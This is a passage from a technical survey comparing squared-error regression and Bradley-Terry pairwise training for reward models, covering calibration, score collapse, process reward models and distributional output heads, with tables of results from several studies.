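In about one in eight pairs, the pairwise comparison favored one of two responses that had the same rating. In another 7% of pairs, the ratings differed but the raters as a group had no preference. Each format therefore has some information that the other lacks, and the amounts are not very different. This may be one reason the two methods performed similarly.

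Pairwise training also used a third fewer responses than regression, yet nearly matched it. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs without an overall preference, which left 6,766 training pairs, or about 13,500 responses. Regression used HelpSteer2's training set, which has about 20,300 rated responses.

Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. In their early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on these converted labels did worse than those trained on real comparisons, so the label format can matter even when the loss stays the same.

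#### The study of 40 base models

Ahrabian and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models from the same 40 base models they used for regression. They trained these models for one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference, compared with two epochs on HelpSteer2 for the regressors. They used held-out preferences both to select the Bradley-Terry checkpoints and to choose the regressors' attribute weights.

They report each model's gain over a Llama model of similar size with the same kind of training. Choosing the best base model in each size group improved on Llama by 3% to 14%. That is larger than the 1.5-point gap between the best regressor and the standard Bradley-Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference, although a relative gain and a gap in points are different measures. These gains do not support a general claim that either regression or Bradley-Terry is better.

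### Two studies of videos

#### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, made a similar comparison with generated videos. They collected 16,000 prompts, produced 108,000 videos with 12 text-to-video models, and formed 182,000 pairs of videos that shared a prompt. Raters compared the videos in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and how well they matched the prompt, and could declare a tie. The same raters also scored each video from 1 to 5.

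Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, either with squared error on the scores or with the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. They used increasing shares of the data for training and kept 13,000 pairs with unseen prompts for validation. Both methods improved with more data, but Bradley-Terry was more accurate at every size. This is evidence about a true reward regressor, although one that scores videos instead of text.

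Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pairs in which both videos have the same score but raters can still see that one is slightly better. But HelpSteer2-Preference also has such pairs, and regression did at least as well there. The structure of the data may also matter, because each video appears in about 3.4 comparisons on average, and these connect several videos for the same prompt into something like a ranking. Each response in HelpSteer2-Preference appears in only one comparison.

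#### Advertisements and clicks

In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) used clicks in place of raters. Their system at ByteDance generates video advertisements for TikTok. It made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random, so every video got a similar number of views. Using only videos with at least 1,000 views, they paired each product's video with the highest click-through rate with the one with the lowest, and collected a million such pairs over a month.

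On 10,000 held-out pairs, a Bradley-Terry model reached 60.85% accuracy, while a pointwise model that predicted a positive or negative label for each video on its own reached 52.92%. A pairwise model that used only the video features, without the audio, storyline and advertising features, still reached 56.55%. The pointwise model learned binary labels, so this experiment does not directly test squared error on ratings.

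Click-through rates can be noisy. If all 12 videos for a product had a true rate of 2% and 1,000 people saw each one, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The highest observed rate would typically be about 2.7% and the lowest about 1.3%, even though the videos were equally good. Some of the million pairs must therefore have labels that no model could predict. Bu and colleagues point out that their reward model also lacks information about individual users, which a production system for predicting clicks would have.

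### Why the results differ

Noise affects both kinds of training, but comparisons remove some forms of it. If a rater is generous, both of that rater's scores go up and the difference between them stays the same. Similarly, an advertisement for a popular product may get more clicks than a better one for an unpopular product, and the time of day or the audience can also affect clicks. When two video advertisements share these conditions, comparing them cancels the shared effects.

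A model can reduce its squared error by predicting those shared effects. Suppose that differences between products account for 90% of the variance in click-through rates. A regressor that predicted each product's average rate would have an $R^2$ of 0.90 but could not choose between two videos for the same product, which is within-prompt collapse. This may partly explain the pointwise model's low accuracy, depending on how Bu and colleagues assigned the positive and negative labels. A single threshold for all products would leave the product effects in the labels, while labelling the best and worst video of each product would remove them.

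Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 seems to depend less on simple properties of the prompt. Its correlation is −0.08 with prompt length and −0.05 with the number of turns in the conversation, so each explains less than 1% of the variance. Other properties, such as question difficulty, could still matter. Having the same person rate both responses one after the other also makes the ratings more like comparisons.

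People do not always compare more reliably than they rate. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five people label videos in two ways. When they judged one video at a time as a pass or a fail, they agreed 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. When they compared two videos, they agreed 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. The result shows that comparisons can be noisy, especially when two videos are similar in quality. It does not show that five-point ratings are reliable, because pass or fail is a coarser judgement than a score from 1 to 5.

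Lian and colleagues then trained with a pairwise loss on the pass and fail labels, pairing any passing video with any failing one, even when their prompts differed. This separates the question that raters answer from the loss that the model minimises, whereas the other studies change both together. Pairs from different prompts make the scores more comparable across prompts, because adding a constant to one prompt's scores then changes the loss.

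Dataset size does not explain the disagreement well. Bradley-Terry was ahead at every size in the video study, and its largest reported advantage was in AgenticGen, on the largest dataset. The two datasets of around 7,000 and a million pairs differ in almost everything else too, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size.

The choice of test may matter more. In the two video studies, the validation pairs came from the same collection process as the training pairs, which favours a model trained on the same task as the test. HelpSteer2-Preference used RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources and were equally new to the regressor and the Bradley-Terry model. A fairer test for videos would include pairs from a different group of raters and a check of the pointwise model against held-out ratings.

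### Why accuracy cannot show collapse

The compressed model in the first section's worked example ranked every pair correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out severe compression. Accuracy near 50% does not show whether scores are compressed either, because random scores reach it whatever their spread.

A constant model produces only ties, so its accuracy is 0% if ties count as errors and 50% if they are broken at random. Lian and colleagues tested several earlier video reward models and marked those whose scores had degenerated to a few discrete values. One of these, LiFT, ranked only 1.75% of pairs correctly on how well videos matched their prompts, which suggests that most pairs were ties and that ties counted as errors. On physical plausibility and deformed subjects, it reached 52.6%, which looks like guessing. Another marked model, VisionReward, combines answers to a yes-or-no checklist,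 so discrete scores do not necessarily indicate failed regression.

The low results for noisy data are not evidence of output collapse. The 70B model trained on HH-RLHF reached only 54.6% on Chat-Hard, but it reached 94.4% on Chat, which would be impossible with constant scores. The pointwise model in AgenticGen was closer to chance, at 52.92%. On 10,000 independent pairs, that is still almost six standard errors above 50%, so its scores carried some information about which advertisement would do better. The model could have reached this accuracy with scores that were almost constant or widely spread.

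Wang and colleagues make the only comment on calibration in these comparisons. They describe their regressors' scores as well calibrated because the scores usually fall between 0 and 4, where each value has a defined meaning. This is a practical advantage over Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed range. But a model that gave every response 2.87, or compressed all its scores into the range 2.5 to 3, would also stay between 0 and 4.

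## Measurements on released reward models

Developers of released reward models usually report ranking accuracy, and other researchers have since measured how the scores vary. No released model in these measurements had a constant output. Researchers have studied calibration less, and none seem to have published a slope and intercept for a released squared-error regressor. Many of the models below were trained on comparisons or on labels for reasoning steps, so their results are only indirect evidence about regressors.

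### Scores that stay within the rating scale

Wang and colleagues call regression scores well calibrated because they usually fall between 0 and 4, but a model that gives every response the same score could also stay in that range. They contrast these scores with those of their best pairwise model, which ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench responses. To make that model, they trained the helpfulness regressor further with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, then extrapolated the change in its weights.

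A score of −33.50 is not a predicted rating, but the pairwise scores might still predict ratings well after a linear conversion. Scores can also be in the correct range and still decrease as the true rating increases. For example, a model that scored every response as 4 minus its true rating would have a calibration slope of −1.

A real test compares scores with held-out ratings. The closest published one is in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select responses across many prompts. For each model, they fitted a straight line from scores to human helpfulness ratings on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, in rotation. Of their six main models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three learned from comparisons and three from pointwise ratings of several attributes. For the latter three, the tests use the helpfulness output. Their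 pointwise training data does not guarantee that they were trained with a squared-error loss.

| Model | Training data | $R^2$ on HelpSteer | $R^2$ on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | comparisons | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | ratings | 0.27 | 0.36 |
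| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Every $R^2$ is above zero, so every model predicted ratings better than a constant would. The pointwise models each did best on the dataset included in their training data, which was HelpSteer for ArmoRM and DPA and HelpSteer2 for URM. On the other dataset, each did about as well as the pairwise models.

An $R^2$ of 0.36 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, so calibrated scores from URM would have about 60% of the spread of the HelpSteer2 ratings. The table doesn't show whether URM's original scores had that spread, because the fitted line corrects the slope and intercept before the test.

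The same study also found scores that stay in range but bunch near the top. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three general language models, which are not reward regressors, to rate HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of the responses, and the median expected rating was between 4.62 and 4.89. The average human rating was 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, which would be 3.87 on the models' scale if the two scales differ only in their starting point.

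Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data with an absolute threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 54% to 60% of the responses for the three pointwise models. The average rating of the kept responses changed by at most 0.13 points, so the thresholds still selected responses of similar quality, but a developer could not have predicted how many they would keep. HelpSteer2's ratings are more spread out, so some of the increase may come from a larger share of highly rated responses.

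### ArmoRM's small score differences

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, is a good example of why the size of score differences can mislead. As *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes, the model predicts 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, called a gating network, uses the prompt to decide how to combine them. If the combination is a weighted sum, the final score is

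$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the prediction for attribute $k$ and $g_k$ its weight for this prompt. The result is not a rating on any single scale. Its size depends on the units of the 19 predictions and on the weights, as well as on the quality of the response.

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for studying the internal workings of reward models, compares ArmoRM with the pairwise Skywork-Llama model. The average score difference within a pair of responses was between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM, depending on the type of pair, and between 4 and 10 for Skywork-Llama. Judged by these numbers alone, ArmoRM's output might seem to have collapsed. Its rankings show that it hadn't:

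| Test, % of comparisons ranked correctly | ArmoRM | Skywork-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs in *reward-lens* | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 55.8 | 49.3 |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the RewardBench results, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports those for RM-Bench, another ranking test. Skywork-Llama did no better than guessing on the hard pairs, even though its score differences were roughly a hundred times as large.

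The spread ratio is therefore meaningful only when scores and ratings have the same units. For a model like ArmoRM, a developer should first fit a line from scores to held-out ratings, or use the correlation, which does not depend on units.

Units do matter in reinforcement learning, but a developer can adjust for them. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study a simplified form of it that multiplies the probability of each response in a fixed pool by $e^{tr}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the response's score and $t$ the strength of optimisation. For small $t$, the new distribution's distance from the original, measured as KL divergence, is

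$$d\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

If the scores are 100 times smaller, the same $t$ moves the distribution 10,000 times less by this measure, and making $t$ 100 times larger restores the effect. The average human rating then rises by approximately

$$\sqrt{2d}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}$$

where $J$ is the human rating. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change this gain at a given $d$. Only a constant score makes the formula undefined, and then no choice of $t$ has any effect.

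ArmoRM's RewardBench result comes from its combined score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reproduced that result to within 1.2 points, but their main tests use the helpfulness output, whose accuracy averages only about 78% across the four RewardBench sections. The helpfulness output, which most resembles a pointwise regressor, thus seems to rank responses less accurately than the combined score that developers normally use.

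### Variation between prompts and within them

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split each model's score variance into a part between prompts and a part between responses to the same prompt. With complete within-prompt collapse, the between-prompt share would be 1. Their HelpSteer2 test set has 519 prompts with two responses each, and the HelpSteer set has 378 prompts with four each. The last two columns show the between-prompt shares on HelpSteer2 after two changes to the test, which the next subsection explains.

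| Source of scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, one fixed prompt | HelpSteer2, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 | – | – |
| Skywork-V2 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| URM | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| DPA | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

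None of these outputs is close to within-prompt collapse. Even with a share of 0.65, the within-prompt standard deviation is 59% of the overall standard deviation. ArmoRM's combined score has a higher share, 0.81 on HelpSteer2, perhaps because its weights depend on the prompt and can shift all of a prompt's scores together.

The share of variance that lies between prompts is much larger for the models' scores than for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, noise in the human ratings explains part of this gap. Only one person rated each response, and independent rating errors add variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that the human share would be 0.32 to 0.55 without this noise, depending on how reliable a single rater is.

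For example, ArmoRM's helpfulness scores, converted to rating units, have a variance between prompts of 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the ratings. Their variance within prompts is only about 0.18, compared with about 0.63 for the ratings. The between-prompt share of the model's variance is high because its scores vary little within prompts. A good regressor's scores should also vary little within prompts if much of the variation in ratings there is noise.

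Noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, where the human share is close to zero with or without the correction. Raters may have exaggerated the difference between two responses because they scored them one after the other. The two datasets also differ in their responses and raters, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not identify the cause.

High shares occur with more than one type of training. All 18 released models in the HelpSteer analysis had shares between 0.45 and 0.65. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, general language models prompted for ratings, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55.

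#### Prompt wording and length

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction to test whether the prompt text causes this clustering. The HelpSteer2 shares stayed between 0.44 and 0.59. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the responses, since two answers to one question usually have the same topic and often a similar style.

The fixed instruction did change which groups of responses scored well. On HelpSteer, the correlation across prompts between the mean score and mean rating of each prompt's responses was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The models thus needed the real prompt to predict which groups people would rate highly.

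Paraphrasing the prompt changed a response's score by an average of only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations. Pairing a response with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 standard deviations for Tulu 3 and by more than 3 for the other five models. Wrong prompts of about the same length as the original caused almost the same drop, so the drop was not due to a mismatch in length.

Response length also explains little of the clustering. Removing the part of the score that length predicts changed the HelpSteer2 shares by at most 0.05. Prompt length, however, was associated with a bias. Among single-turn prompts, all 17 models tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of those responses were only 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A calibration slope for the whole dataset would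 not reveal such a bias.

Formatting mattered more than wording. Removing the marker at the end of the response reduced URM's penalty for a wrong prompt from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations and raised its HelpSteer2 share from 0.34 to 0.57. A small formatting error can therefore remove most of the sensitivity to the prompt in a model that computes its score from the last token.

#### Centring scores within each prompt

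If score differences between prompts were mostly error, removing them should bring scores closer to human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by centring each score on the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and uncentred human ratings across all responses.

| Model | HelpSteer, original | HelpSteer, centred | HelpSteer2, original | HelpSteer2, centred |
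|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| URM | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| DPA | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Centring reduced agreement for every model on HelpSteer, where human ratings vary between prompts. On HelpSteer2, where they vary little, agreement rose slightly for four models and fell for two.

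Another check supports this explanation. The researchers correlated the mean score of half of a prompt's responses with the mean human rating of the other half, so that no response contributed to both means. On HelpSteer the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the two halves of the human ratings, so the scores contain information about which prompts tend to receive good responses. On HelpSteer2 the correlation was close to zero.

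This information is useful for filtering a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses, first by their original scores and then by centred scores. This time they centred each score on those of 12 separate responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. The responses selected by the original scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It did not change the order of responses to any prompt, so the whole loss came from selecting more responses to prompts with lower-rated responses. Best-of-N sampling would have given the same results with either set of scores.

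A repeat of the test checked whether responses followed explicit instructions. Centring reduced the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. On news summaries, the content score of the selected set fell for five of the six models but rose slightly for ArmoRM.

### Process reward models

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the final response. Developers often interpret these scores as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer, which makes calibration easier to test than with human ratings. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of Qwen-PRM, which was trained on a filtered combination of human and automatic step labels, and Shepherd-PRM, which was trained only on automatic ones. Process reward models are usually trained with a classification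 loss, so these tests are not direct evidence about squared-error regression.

To estimate the true success rates, Park and colleagues had a language model write several solutions to each problem. They cut each solution off after every step and had the same language model continue many times from that point. They used the share of continuations that reached the correct answer as the estimated success rate and subtracted it from the reward model's score.

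The scores were too high more often than too low. The errors ranged up to about 1, with a visible peak there in some cases. An error near 1 means that the reward model was almost certain of success when almost every continuation failed. Random variation between continuations can't explain the peak. If a partial solution had a 90% chance of success, eight independent continuations would all fail only once in 100 million attempts.

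Both reward models overestimated success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the reward models' training data, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, which are harder and less similar to that data. Accurate scoring is difficult partly because the reward model has no information about which language model will continue the solution. If a strong model would succeed 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, no single score is right for both.

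#### Predicting a low estimate

Park and colleagues wanted to use the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt has a success probability $p$, the number needed for at least one correct solution with probability $C$ is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 90% chance, a predicted $p$ of 0.5 gives four attempts. If the true $p$ is 0.2, four attempts succeed only 59% of the time, and the problem needs 11.

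Even a calibrated average can cause this mistake. Suppose that half of the problems have a $p$ of 0.2 and half a $p$ of 0.8, and that the reward model cannot tell them apart. A score of 0.5 is calibrated but leads to too few attempts on the harder half. Park and colleagues therefore replaced the output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the quantile $\beta$, the loss is

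$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the estimated success rate and $\hat r$ the prediction. With $\beta=0.1$, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. The best prediction is then a value that the true rate falls below only 10% of the time. In the example it is 0.2, which gives the required 11 attempts.

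They trained only the new output layer, using the success rates they had estimated from continuations. They found that temperature scaling, the usual correction, was inadequate. It divides the model's outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities, so it can't correct errors that differ between problems with the same score. The new method had a lower calibration error than the alternatives they tested, and choosing the number of attempts this way saved computation while maintaining accuracy. But the low quantile is deliberately below the average success rate, so it isn't calibrated in the sense used for rewards.

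### Finding the cause of a pattern

The released models differ in base model, training data and loss, so their scores can't show which of these caused a pattern. Small differences between the models may also be due to chance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 0.6-billion-parameter regressor five times on HelpSteer2 data, changing only the seed, and its between-prompt share on the HelpSteer2 test set varied from 0.29 to 0.46. Skywork-Llama's training comparisons include 94 of the 511 different opening prompts in that test set, which further complicates the comparison.

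Training otherwise identical models can isolate a cause. For example, the squared error for the responses to one prompt has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl((r_i-\bar r)-(s_i-\bar s)\bigr)^2+(\bar r-\bar s)^2$$

The last term trains the model to match the prompt's mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer with this term, without it, and with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts. With the correct means, the 30% of test responses that the model scored highest had an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 both without the term and with shuffled means. Dropping the term raised ranking accuracy within prompts only slightly, from 75.3% to 76.1%. Everything else was the same, so the higher average rating must come from the correct means.

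They also trained models on HelpSteer2 pairs with either squared error or the Bradley-Terry loss. They tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each loss, then tried each loss with the other's settings. The table gives the average between-prompt share on HelpSteer2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

| Loss | Settings tuned for squared error | Settings tuned for Bradley-Terry |
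|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Squared error gave the lower share in both columns. This fits the theory, because only squared error penalises adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt. But the difference was 0.21 when each loss used settings tuned for it, and only 0.08 when both used the settings tuned for squared error. Someone who saw only the separately tuned models could easily attribute the whole difference to the loss.

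## Experiments that change the loss, the output head or the calibration

Changing one part of a reward model tests whether that part caused the problem. Extra comparisons should help if a regressor ranks responses badly because it has seen too few ratings, while a simple correction after training should be enough if the only problem is the scale of its scores. In the experiments below, extra comparisons improved ranking, and recalibration with about a hundred labels removed most of the calibration error without changing the ranking. The experiments on true regressors measured only ranking and its effect on policies, so the evidence on spread and calibration comes from pairwise models and classifiers.

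### Starting a pairwise model from a regressor

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and others from their own helpfulness regressor, which already scored 93.0 on RewardBench.

| Bradley-Terry loss | Started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Started from the regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
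| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

All three losses scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher when training started from the regressor. Only the scaled loss improved on the regressor's own score, by 0.7 points, or about 21 RewardBench tasks. The team chose checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which tends to inflate the results.

The gain could come from the pairwise loss or from new information in the comparisons. Wang and colleagues repeated the scaled run with comparisons derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings, which add no information beyond the ratings themselves. That model's four category scores average 92.9, no better than the regressor's. This suggests that the original comparisons helped because they separate some responses with equal ratings, and that changing the loss did little by itself. Data cleaning mattered about as much as the starting point: when the team did not remove the 10% of prompts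 on which raters disagreed most, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

The model ranked responses better but no longer kept to the regressor's scale of 0 to 4. After training with the scaled loss and extrapolation of the weight changes, a response that scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

### Joint training in SMORM

A model can keep its rating scale if squared error stays in the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed SMORM, which trains one language model with two heads. One head learns from comparisons and the other from ratings of several attributes:

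$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(u^{\top}h(x,y_c)-u^{\top}h(x,y_r)\bigr)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|V^{\top}h(x,y)-s\bigr\|^2$$

Here $u$ holds the weights of the pairwise head, $V$ has one column of weights for each attribute, and $s$ is the list of attribute ratings. The two expectations can be taken over datasets with different prompts and responses, which is useful because comparisons are easier to collect than careful ratings of five attributes.

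The suspected cause here is that the regressor has too few good ratings to learn which features matter. Comparisons might supply the missing information through the shared vector $h$. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two base models. The comparisons came from Unified-Feedback, and the ratings came from either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. The table gives ranking accuracy for the mean of the attribute scores.

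| Base model | Pairs added | Ratings | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

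Joint training helped in every row, but it did little for fine distinctions. In the last row, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 83.6% on the Safety pairs but only from 60.1% to 61.8% on Chat-Hard. In the third row, Chat-Hard accuracy fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

Two things besides the loss could explain the gains. The joint models saw far more data than the regressors, and an equal number of extra ratings might have helped as much. The mean of HelpSteer2's attributes is also a poor ranking score, because it rewards verbosity and complexity as much as helpfulness. In those two rows, joint training may partly work by making that average less harmful. Zhang and colleagues later trained a small network to weight the attributes for each prompt. With it, their 7B model reached 89.0 on RewardBench, just above the 88.8 of the 70B HelpSteer2 regressor, but the weighting network had also learned from comparisons.

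The ratings also improved the pairwise head. On Gemma 2B, its RewardBench score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 with HelpSteer2 and from 68.2 to 72.8 with UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the pairwise head and scored them with a separate 7B reward model instead of people. When the reward model used for training was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the 7B model's score rose slowly and then fell, while the training score kept rising. With SMORM, both scores kept rising. This is evidence that ratings can make a pairwise model harder to exploit, though the 7B reward model has faults of its own.

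### What a low squared error guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a low squared error limits ranking mistakes. Let $g$ be the true scores of two responses A and B, and let the errors be $\delta_A=r_A-g_A$ and $\delta_B=r_B-g_B$. The predicted gap between the responses differs from the true gap by $\delta_A-\delta_B$. If the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of $M$, the typical size of this difference is $\sqrt{2M}$. The logistic function never rises more steeply than 1/4, which gives their lemma for the predicted preference probability $P$ and the true one $P^*$:

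$$\mathbb{E}\,|P-P^*|\le\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2M}$$

The constant depends on the errors being independent. If the two errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, the gap is off by $2\sqrt{M}$, and the limit has to be $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{M}$.

In either form, the lemma bounds the error in a probability, which is different from the chance of ordering a pair wrongly. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with $M=0.25$, or about half a point on the rating scale, the lemma gives the same bound of 0.18 for every pair, however far apart the true scores are.

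| True gap | True preference probability | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 99.8% |

In the first row, any predicted probability between 0.35 and 0.70 is within 0.18 of the truth, and predictions in that range can rank either response first. The guarantee is therefore useful for responses that differ a lot but almost useless for close ones.

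It doesn't rule out within-prompt collapse either. If two responses should score 3.1 and 2.9 and a regressor gives both 3.0, its squared error on each is only 0.01 and its preference probability is off by only 0.05, but its scores don't show which response is better.

By a further theorem in the paper, joint training lowers the squared error of both heads once the samples are large. The theorem assumes that a single set of network weights is right for both tasks, so data for one task also helps to estimate the weights for the other. In the terms of the earlier theory, joint training reduces the estimation error $\tau^2$ but does not change the noise in the ratings. The scores should therefore be more accurate, but the theorem does not imply that they will be more widely spread.

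### Predicting a distribution over ratings

Another change is to the head. Instead of one number, it can predict how likely each rating is. Suppose that raters score two responses as follows:

| | Rating 0 | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Mean | Chance of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky joke | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Bland answer | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.4 | 40% |

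A squared-error regressor should score both responses at 2.4, although nobody gave either one that score. The identical scores hide people's disagreement about the joke, which nobody rated close to 2.4, and their rough agreement about the other response.

#### Classification over score bins

The simplest distributional head has one output for each rating level and turns the outputs into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy

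$$-\sum_{k} q_k\log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose level $k$. The minimum is at $p_k=q_k$. To get a single score, a developer can take the mean, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, which is 2.4 for both responses.

A classification head has the same best mean score as a regressor trained with squared error, so it shouldn't widen scores that are narrow because the ratings are noisy. It can, however, change the course of training. A head that starts with equal probabilities for the ratings 80 to 100 has an initial mean of 90, which avoids the large offset that harmed the wine-review regressor. Its scores also can't leave the rating scale.

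A model with this head can still collapse by predicting the overall rating frequencies for every response. Its loss then levels off at the entropy of those frequencies, just as the squared error of a collapsed regression model levels off at the variance of the ratings.

Using classification for a regression task is well known from reinforcement learning. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) used it to train value functions, which estimate the future reward from a given situation.

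#### Ordinal and quantile heads

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels. If the true rating is 4, a head that puts the remaining probability on 0 has the same loss as one that puts it on 3. An ordinal head builds in the order by predicting the chance that the rating exceeds each level:

$$P(s>k)=\sigma\bigl(f(x,y)-t_k\bigr)$$

The thresholds $t_k$ are the same for all responses, and only the number $f$ varies. If $f$ is constant, the model has collapsed as completely as any regressor. No choice of $f$ and thresholds can fit both of the responses above, because a higher $f$ raises the chance of exceeding every level, while the bland answer is more likely than the joke to exceed 0 but less likely to exceed 2.

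A quantile head predicts the values below which given shares of the ratings fall, using the loss that Park and colleagues applied to process reward models. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied the approach to reward models. At the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% levels, the joke's quantiles are 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the bland answer's are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both sets average 2.4, but the joke's are more spread out. Absolute error estimates only the median, which can make a constant prediction optimal. Predicting several quantiles avoids this problem because the lower quantiles can still differ when nearly every response has a median rating of 4.

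These heads can learn disagreement only if the data preserves it. HelpSteer2 keeps the three most similar ratings, which would mostly hide disagreement. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 for the joke would become three 4s.

#### Is the head at fault?

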